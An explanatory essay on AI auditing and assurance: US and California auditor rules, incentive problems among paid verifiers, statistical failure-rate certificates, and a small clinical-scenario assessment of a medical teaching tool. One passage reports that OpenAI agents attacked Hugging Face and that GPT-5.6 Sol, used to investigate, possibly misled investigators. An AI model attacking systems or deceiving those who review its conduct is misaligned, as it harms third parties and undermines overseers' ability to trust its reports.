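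The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If a company announces on 1 January that it has an auditor, a reader can conclude only that it has hired one.

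A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. Starting early lets the auditor learn how the company works, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later have to judge its own work.

The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls function as intended, but the December statement, quoted by CNA (2026), refers to an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". The first task is much narrower. If a company designs a monitor to check three-quarters of its agents' activity, and the monitor does so, the control functions as intended, whether or not a quarter is too much to leave unchecked. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord provides no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

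### California's verification laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

The first, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may conduct a "covered" audit, which examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out the independence rules. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations. Registered auditors must display their registration number in advertisements,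 but it shows only that they have registered, not that the state has tested their skill.

The second law, SB 813, adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. Newsom has brought forward the state's deadline for publishing the criteria for becoming an IVO from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the scheme is not a state endorsement of any AI system. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

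An IVO's designation is thus evidence about the auditor, not about the models it examines. An earlier version of the bill, as described by the California State Assembly, included an AI standards and safety commission and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Under the enacted law, working groups help identify standards, and each applicant proposes the benchmarks and methods it will use.

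In November a state report recommended going further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed organisations would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. Regulators would see the kind of evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI removed from METR's published work, although the public might not. The recommendations have no force unless the legislature adopts them.

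### The criteria available to auditors

At the end of 2026, most of the criteria available to auditors concern how a company works. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 cover management, and the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894 cover the handling of risk. Auditors can also use a company's own promises as criteria. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the summary of existing law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

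An audit against a company's own framework can find faults, such as a promised test that nobody ran. But a company that promises little can pass easily, and an auditor might give clean reports to two companies whose models carry very different risks. Auditors have no agreed level of risk at which a frontier model should fail.

CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature. CDEI doubted that voluntary certificates could establish trust while many AI standards were unfinished. ISO/IEC 42001, then awaiting approval, is now in use, but the doubt still applies to claims about what a model does.

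### Licensed verifiers and the credit-rating objection

California's IVOs are based on a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a law and AI scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and on a similar one from the non-profit Fathom. The government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. Developers who opted in would gain some protection from lawsuits, and a verifier that failed to ensure the outcomes could lose its licence. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on California's November report.

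One advantage is that elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, while specialists worked out how to measure it. Governments may struggle to hire enough of those specialists or to update tests as quickly as models change. Verifiers would also compete, which might encourage them to develop better tests, and companies would no longer be the only judges of their own models.

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that competition would have the opposite effect. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to rate them. If an agency refused a bundle the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor. The agencies had government approval, but strict ones would have lost business immediately, while any penalty for lax ratings was years away and unlikely to threaten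 their survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to respond to the same incentives by applying the lowest standard the government allows and competing on speed and cost.

The penalties for bad work can be small even when the failure is public. Scholl notes that the accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a $745,000 fine. Verifiers of catastrophic risk might face even less pressure, because a lax verifier could work for years without an accident exposing it. The small number of frontier developers adds to the problem, since losing one of six possible clients could be disastrous for a specialist firm.

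A state that licenses verifiers can withdraw a licence before an accident happens, but it first needs to know which verifiers do poor work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies. Such a body could have a second team repeat a sample of audits. It could also give auditors a model with a known hidden fault and see whether they find it.

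### Who pays the auditor

SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, though the IVO may still hope for another contract, which is central to Scholl's objection.

Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports a proposal by Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. An auditor paid from a pool would have less reason to please a particular company, but would still need that company's permission for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. In CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill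 switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, a METR employee describes "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, although METR takes no money from them. Pooled funding would work better if auditors also had a legal right of access.

An auditor that charges no fee may still depend on a company for resources. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is as much as *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates an entire AAL-1 audit would cost. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them.

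California's expert group recommended that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would stop companies from looking for more lenient ones. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. It would remove competition for customers, which is the kind that corrupted credit ratings. But the state could preserve another kind by assigning more work to auditors who did well when their audits were repeated and who found faults planted to test them. This would take a capable public body, which the licensing proposals were partly meant to avoid relying on.

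More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking companies to use evaluators who control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. They also want each company to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. A company would find it harder to use a lenient auditor's report to deflect scrutiny if a stricter auditor had seen the same evidence.

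Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. Both could be right, because the effect may depend on whether the law prescribes a procedure companies can easily complete or a result they have to achieve.

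### Certificates that state a failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certificates based on a result. They criticize the EU AI Act and similar rules for requiring acceptable risk without quantifying it. In their scheme, a regulator sets a tolerable failure probability (δ) and an input domain (the range of conditions in which the system must work). Testers then calculate an upper bound on the failure rate in that domain, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

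The regulator's choice is a value judgement, which Levy and Perl compare to setting a speed limit. They want the regulator to make it in public and before the test. Anyone can then challenge the number, and another assessor can repeat the test without access to the model's internals. The refund test worked in much the same way, with a threshold of 1% and October's chats as the domain.

Their example is a car's emergency braking system that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. The method begins with a photograph that the network classifies correctly:

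1. A program makes many slightly altered copies, for instance with added glare, scratches or electronic noise.
2. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a bell curve, and transforms them mathematically if they do not.
4. From the curve, it calculates the probability that an alteration would produce a wrong answer.

The program repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

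Some conditions are more common than others, so the regulator divides δ between them. If w is the share of driving time spent in a condition and p is the failure probability in it, the total must satisfy

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ ≤ δ.

If δ is one in a billion per hour, the limit can be divided among conditions using invented frequencies in which noise is always present, glare affects 1% of driving and scratches affect 0.1%. The regulator could allow failure probabilities of 0.5 in a billion for noise, 30 in a billion for glare and 200 in a billion for scratches. Weighted by how often each condition occurs, these contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in a billion, which add up to δ. If glare turns out to be twice as common, the total rises to 1.3 in a billion and the system no longer meets the limit, even though its software is the same.

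The example is less practical than it looks. Levy and Perl calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that makes few assumptions about the data. Even if every photograph had a measured failure probability of zero, 99% confidence would require

n = ln(100) / (2δ²)

photographs. For a δ of 1% that is about 23,000. For one in a billion it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take some 73,000 years at a million photographs a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is conservative. Simply counting failures would take about 4.6 billion independent trials without one, but no one has that many independent photographs of pedestrians. Aircraft manufacturers do not reach one in a billion by testing either.

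The method's reliance on a bell curve is another weakness. A probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, far beyond the range that a few thousand altered copies would cover. In one check on a language model, the method estimated that 94.44% of answers would survive typing errors, and the true figure was 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters when the limit is 5%, but it is more than a million times as large as one in a billion.

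### What the number would omit

The method starts from photographs that the network already classifies correctly, so the number measures how stable the right answers are. Pedestrians that the network misses in a clear photograph do not affect the number. A regulator would need a separate limit on ordinary errors.

An average failure rate can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose that children make up 10% of pedestrians, and that the system fails for 5.5% of them and 0.5% of everyone else. The average is 1%, so a certificate that the average failure rate is at most 1% would be correct. Levy and Perl leave fairness and explanations of the system's decisions to other rules.

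These certificates also exclude deliberate attacks, because the calculation treats alterations as random, while an attacker searches for one that causes a failure. Even without an attacker, random sampling can miss a narrow weakness, and then the certified failure rate will be too low. The certificate applies only in the conditions the regulator included. If those did not include snow, it does not apply in snow, and the car needs some way to detect that it has left the certified conditions. A material update to the software requires a new test.

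Levy and Perl accept that language models' scores often fail the bell-curve check when the alterations are typing errors, so the method cannot issue a formal guarantee. They suggest finding another kind of alteration that passes, such as replacing words with synonyms. That might work statistically, but the certificate would then cover alterations chosen because they suit the method, rather than the typing errors customers make.

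The proposal is most useful where a regulator can describe the conditions of use and accept a failure rate that testers can measure, such as 1% for a refund chatbot. The conditions of use are much harder to describe for a general-purpose agent that works for days with other people's files, because there is no comparable list of its inputs. The agent's actions also change the inputs it receives next, so a certificate based on altered copies of single inputs would leave out most of what it does.

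## A 25-scenario assessment: writing a claim no wider than its evidence

Levy and Perl's certificates would state a failure rate, which requires a description of ordinary use and a great many tests. The AI Assurance Lab at UMass Chan Medical School offers a much smaller assessment. Its staff put 25 clinical scenarios to one version of an AI tool, clinicians review the answers, and the lab reports their findings. The lab assesses tools for continuing medical education (CME), the courses doctors take to stay up to date. A doctor might ask one of these tools how to treat high blood pressure in an older patient and receive a summary with references.

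The leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) promised far more in late 2023, when they proposed a national network of labs to assure that the use of medical AI was "fair, appropriate, valid, effective, and safe". CHAI later scrapped the labs, as Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* recounts. The lab at UMass Chan Medical School states in *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment* that its result is not a certification, an approval or an "assurance of future performance".

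### How the assessment works

UMass Chan Medical School's *AI-Enabled CME Assessment* limits each assessment to one teaching activity, in one version and configuration, for one group of learners and one intended use. The company supplies a stable test environment, and the lab's technical staff confirm it matches the agreed configuration before testing.

The first set of scenarios covers adult primary care. For each one, the lab's team writes down the clinical context, what a good answer must include, which errors are unacceptable and how to score the answer. If a doctor asks about a new headache in a 70-year-old, for example, the team might require the answer to mention giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can quickly cause blindness if untreated. Clinical and methodology reviewers check the whole set before the lab locks it, so nobody can relax the criteria after seeing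 a tool's answers.

The reviewers assess accuracy, completeness, harmful errors or omissions, the quality of the sources, how the tool conveys uncertainty, and whether commercial interests have influenced the answer. According to UMass Chan Medical School's *Assessment Process*, a senior clinician provides an independent second review and helps settle any material findings. The company may correct factual mistakes about its system in the draft report, but it can't change the criteria or the ratings.

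The lab also keeps the scenarios secret, according to UMass Chan Medical School's *Scenario Packages*, and reuses them from one assessment to the next. These policies conflict to some extent, because the company's own system receives the questions during the test and may log them. Unless the lab prevents this, good results in a second assessment with the same scenarios are weaker evidence than good results in the first.

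### What 25 clean answers would show

Suppose the lab puts each scenario once to version 3.1 of a tool, as a single question, and the reviewers find no harmful error or omission. This result is invented. If the 25 questions were a random sample of what doctors ask, the zero-failure bound would put the rate of harmful answers below 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11%, with 95% confidence. (Srivastava's refund example gave 13.7% for the same count because it used a two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions.)

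But the lab chose the scenarios by hand, so we can't infer a failure rate from the results. UMass Chan Medical School's *Assessment Framework* describes the set as "purposive" and warns readers not to treat the findings as estimates of performance across all of a tool's use. Suppose 5% of doctors' real questions concern drug doses for patients with failing kidneys, and the tool gets half of them dangerously wrong. Then 2.5% of all its answers are harmful, but it could pass a set that contains no such question every time. The scenarios could also overstate how often a tool fails, because those about urgent situations are probably harder than ordinary questions. A tool that failed several of them might rarely fail in practice.

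Choosing scenarios by hand is still a sensible way to look for faults. If questions about emergencies make up 1% of ordinary use, a random sample of 25 has only a 22% chance of including at least one. The lab loses little by not sampling randomly, since a bound of 11% would still allow one harmful answer in nine.

The assessment also ran each scenario only once, so a tool that gives a dangerous answer to a particular question one time in ten will usually pass that scenario.

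The lab could justify this claim:

> Between 9 and 13 November 2026, clinicians reviewed one answer from version 3.1, in the listed configuration, to each of 25 chosen questions on adult primary care. They found no harmful error or omission under criteria set beforehand.

A reader may reasonably trust the tool somewhat more after this assessment. How much more depends, as in Kaur's calculations, on how often a bad tool would fail the same scenarios. The lab could measure this by running the scenarios on a few tools it knows to be unreliable.

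### Evidence for wider claims

A buyer would rather hear that harmful errors occur in under 1% of answers in ordinary use. To support that claim, the lab would have to draw real questions at random from the tool's logs. If reviewers found no harmful errors in 299 answers, the upper bound on the error rate would be just under 1%. If they overlook one harmful answer in five, they would need 373 clean answers. If they overlook none but find one harmful answer, they would need about 470 answers in total. A tool with a true rate of 0.5% is well within the limit but has only a 22% chance of producing 299 clean answers, so a careful lab would plan a larger sample that allows for a few failures. It should also take only one question from each doctor, because one person's questions tend to be alike. A new tool has no logs, so the company would have to collect questions in a pilot.

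If the buyer also wants the claim to hold after the next update, the simplest evidence is to repeat the test on the new version before doctors use it. The company could also promise to release only updates that pass that test, and let the lab check that it does. The claim would then be about the company's release procedure.

Without either, the buyer has only the tool's history to go on. If all ten past updates have passed, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to manufacturers gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of passing, or about 92%. That assumes the next update resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful if the company switches to a different underlying model. Even without an update, an answer that was correct in November may become wrong if a medical society revises its guideline in March.

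No study could prove that a tool will never harm a patient, but researchers could test the claim that patients do no worse when their doctors use it. Even a perfect score on the 25 scenarios would provide little evidence about this claim, because a doctor may notice a mistake in an answer or misapply a correct one. Srivastava therefore separates the probability of a failure, the probability that it leads to harm, and the severity of that harm.

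Worcester Business Journal's *Making sure AI works* reports that the lab examines whether clinicians understand an AI tool's output and put it in context, and that it runs tests through the school's simulation centre. To measure effects on patients, researchers would need a randomised trial like the one MetroHealth ran on its sepsis alarm. If 2% of patients normally suffer an avoidable complication, a trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.5%. In practice it would need more, because outcomes for patients of the same doctor are not independent, and few companies would pay for a trial that large to test a teaching tool.

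### A claim record

A claim record states a claim and its limits together so that readers see both. Here is a record for the invented result.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 3.1, with its model, instructions, retrieval sources and guardrails listed |
| Claim | Clinicians found no harmful error or omission in 25 answers |
| Population and conditions | Chosen text questions on adult primary care, from doctors; not a sample of real questions |
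| Method and effort | One answer per question, two clinical reviewers, criteria fixed beforehand, 9 to 13 November 2026 |
| Result and uncertainty | 0 of 25; no failure rate follows |
| Assessor's access and independence | Use of the finished tool and a description of its configuration; outside lab, fee from the company |
| Assumptions | Doctors use the configuration that the lab tested; the company had not seen the questions; the reviewers recognised harmful errors |
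| Not tested | Other specialties, follow-up questions, repeated answers, effects on doctors' decisions, patients' health |
| Expiry and invalidating changes | 13 May 2027, or earlier if the model, instructions, sources, guardrails or intended use change |
| Decision it supports | A small supervised pilot, but not general release |

The lab already collects most of this. According to UMass Chan Medical School's *Preparing for an Assessment*, applicants supply the model's name and version, prompt structure, retrieval sources, guardrails and known limitations. They also name the role with authority to suspend the tool. DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, a template for assessors, adds a list of people interviewed and documents reviewed, which helps readers judge how much work went into an opinion.

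The lab's published list of report contents omits an expiry date and the decision that the findings support. It does include changes that may trigger a reassessment: a new version, or material changes to the instructions, sources, guardrails, intended use or learners. These are all changes to the tool or its use, but a fixed expiry date would also cover changes in medicine and unreported changes to the tool.

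The assessor has to set the date by judgement, because 25 answers from one week in November don't show how long the finding will hold. The assessor can consider how often the guidelines change and how much damage an outdated answer could do. Srivastava suggests that permission to use a system should last at most 90 days where the risks need the closest monitoring and at most a year where they need the least, but describes these figures as illustrative.

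### Statuses and changes

Srivastava's R-BED proposal, published in November 2026, gives every claim one of four statuses.

| Status | Meaning | Example for the teaching tool |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence is adequate, but only for the stated version, population, period and conditions | "No harmful error in the 25 answers" |
| Refuted | The evidence shows a violation | "Every reference is real", after a reviewer finds an invented one |
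| Unresolved | Crucial evidence is missing, unsuitable or too uncertain | "Under 1% in ordinary use" |
| Not applicable | A documented reason shows that the claim does not arise | "The tool keeps patients' records private", if it holds none |

The most useful of these is "unresolved", because people easily mistake a lack of evidence of failure for a pass. Under Srivastava's rules, nobody may put a system into full use while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. The claim of "under 1%" would still be unresolved even if the 25 questions had been a random sample, since the upper bound of 11% is far above 1%.

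When a component of the system changes, the effect on the evidence depends on the size of the change and on how heavily the assessor has said the evidence relies on that component.

| How strongly the evidence depends on the component | Small patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Moderately | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

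The 25 answers depend critically on the underlying model. After a minor update to the model, the company could keep relying on the answers for its existing use until a stated deadline, but could not use them to justify expanding that use. After a major change, the answers would no longer count and the claim would become unresolved. If an assessor lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, which gives assessors a reason to list them.

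Nobody has tested this scheme empirically, and its only worked example is the invented refund agent. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether trained reviewers would give the same claim the same status and whether teams could keep such records at an acceptable cost. Srivastava also warns that a record can follow every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. The four statuses are simple enough to use now, but the table of changes needs a trial on real products before anyone relies on it.

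### Acting on incomplete evidence

Twenty-five acceptable answers are too little evidence to justify giving a tool to every doctor in the country, but an education provider has options besides full release and refusal. Srivastava's five options are to deploy the system, restrict it, refer the decision to a higher authority, fix a fault and retest, or stop. Restriction is meant for incomplete evidence and requires explicit limits on who uses the system, how much and for how long.

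For example, the provider could invite 300 doctors to ask the tool one question each, and have a clinician review every answer. The pilot can produce at most 300 harmful answers, whatever the failure rate. If the review finds none, the provider also has its evidence for "under 1%", as long as these doctors ask the same kinds of question as other doctors.

Where the possible harm is severe or irreversible, Srivastava would require a safeguard outside the model as well as a limit on the pilot's size, with test evidence that the safeguard prevents that kind of harm. A small pilot does not protect a patient whose doctor gets a wrong answer about a dose. In the refund example, the agent could handle 5% of support tickets for 30 days because separate services blocked forbidden refunds and kept customers' data apart. The education provider could have the clinician approve each answer before the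 doctor sees it. It could also test and then install a filter that replaces answers about doses with a link to the official drug label.

The amount of evidence a buyer needs also depends on the use. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* points out that a system for medical transcription must make fewer errors than one that takes notes at meetings. A professor who edits the quiz questions that the teaching tool drafts can accept a higher error rate than a doctor who asks it about a patient.

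Sometimes the evidence is too weak for the decision, and a bolder claim would not make it stronger. If a clinician needs ten minutes to review an answer, reviewing 299 answers takes about 50 hours. Buyers can decide whether to pay for that review if they can see what evidence is missing, but they may not realise any is missing if they read that the tool is "clinically validated".

### Disclaimers and responsibility

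Assessors have an interest in disclaimers, because a lab is harder to blame for a tool's failure if it has said its findings are no assurance of future performance. Financial auditors have faced the complaint that their disclaimers are self-serving for about 50 years, and *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) reviews 88 articles about the expectation gap behind that complaint.

The accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided the gap into three parts. In her 1993 survey in New Zealand, 34% of it consisted of unreasonable expectations, such as that an auditor will catch every fraud. Another 50% consisted of duties that auditors could reasonably perform but that existing standards did not require, and the remaining 16% was required work that the public thought auditors did badly. By that measure, about two-thirds of the problem lay with the profession and its rules. A later comparison, however,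 found that unreasonable expectations were the main component in Britain.

The same division helps to separate fair disclaimers from evasive ones. No one can reasonably expect 25 scenarios to show that no patient will come to harm, and the lab is right to say so. But once a tool has thousands of users, a buyer can reasonably expect someone to check a random sample of real answers, since that takes a few weeks of one clinician's time. If assessors never offered such a check, they would be using their disclaimers to excuse a deficient standard. In financial auditing, repeated scandals led regulators to gradually increase auditors' responsibility for detecting fraud. In *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), the accountants' association ACCA also rejects the idea that public misunderstanding excuses poor audits.

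A narrow claim can make an assessor easier to hold responsible. A lab is plainly wrong if its record names version 3.1 but it tested version 3.0, or if it changed the criteria after seeing the answers. It is much harder to show that a lab was wrong to call a tool "safe", since people can argue about what the word meant. A buyer should let a lab disclaim responsibility for matters it did not test, but not for its findings.

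Someone still has to check the assessors. According to Quick, stricter monitoring of auditors helped narrow parts of the expectation gap in Britain, while the same parts widened in New Zealand, which lacked such monitoring.

If a law asks for evidence that assessors have no way to obtain, better assessors would not help. Seth and Sankarapu call this the "audit gap". They distinguish it from the gap auditors describe, which concerns what the public expects, because theirs concerns the access that a rule presumes. If a regulator wants proof that a model has no hidden objective, and the assessor can see only the model's answers, the honest status is "unresolved".

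### Readers who ignore the limits

Evidence from financial auditing suggests that many readers misunderstand what an audit covers. ACCA surveyed 11,000 members of the public in 11 countries, and only 34% chose the correct description of what an auditor does, with 25% doing so in Britain. Across all the countries, 55% agreed that companies would not fail if auditors did their job properly. In an American study that Quick cites, many professional investors also believed that auditors had checked information outside the financial statements when nobody had.

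Longer explanations often fail to help. *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012) describes an experiment in which German auditors and users of financial statements read either a bare audit opinion or one with the explanations that an international standard had introduced. The explanations did not reduce the gap between the two groups' views. Coram and Wang (2020) tested disclosing "key audit matters", the issues that needed most of the auditor's attention. These disclosures did not narrow the gap either, and in some conditions readers' views of the accounts' reliability moved further from the auditors'. A 2019 experiment did find that such disclosures lowered readers' sense of how much assurance they had. But in an early British study, a longer report raised expectations about matters it did not cover. A page of limitations could similarly make an AI assessment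 look more thorough than it was.

Direct comparisons seem to work better. Accountants give "reasonable" assurance after a full audit and "limited" assurance after less work. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, found that readers could not tell the two kinds of report apart unless each report stated how its amount of evidence and level of assurance differed from the other kind. With that comparison, even less informed readers could tell them apart. A claim record could make the same kind of comparison: "Clinicians reviewed 25 chosen answers. To estimate a failure rate below 1%, they would have to review at least 299 drawn at random."

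The AI Assurance Levels proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* would also let readers compare levels of assurance, but readers may still trust the lower levels too much. In the experiments reported in *Managing Expectations*, investors distinguished limited from reasonable assurance of companies' sustainability information but did not lower their confidence enough when it was limited.

Training narrows the gap in many of the studies that Quick reviews, though nobody can train millions of investors. The people who choose AI tools for medical courses are a much smaller group, so training them is realistic. But they may never see the full report, because the lab gives it to the company that applied. The lab could require any company that advertises the result to print the claim and its expiry date alongside the result.

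Some limits can take effect even if nobody reads them. An education provider could store the assessed version and the expiry date in the software doctors use to access the tool, and have that software block the tool when the version changes or the date passes. Someone would then have to look at the record before switching the tool back on.
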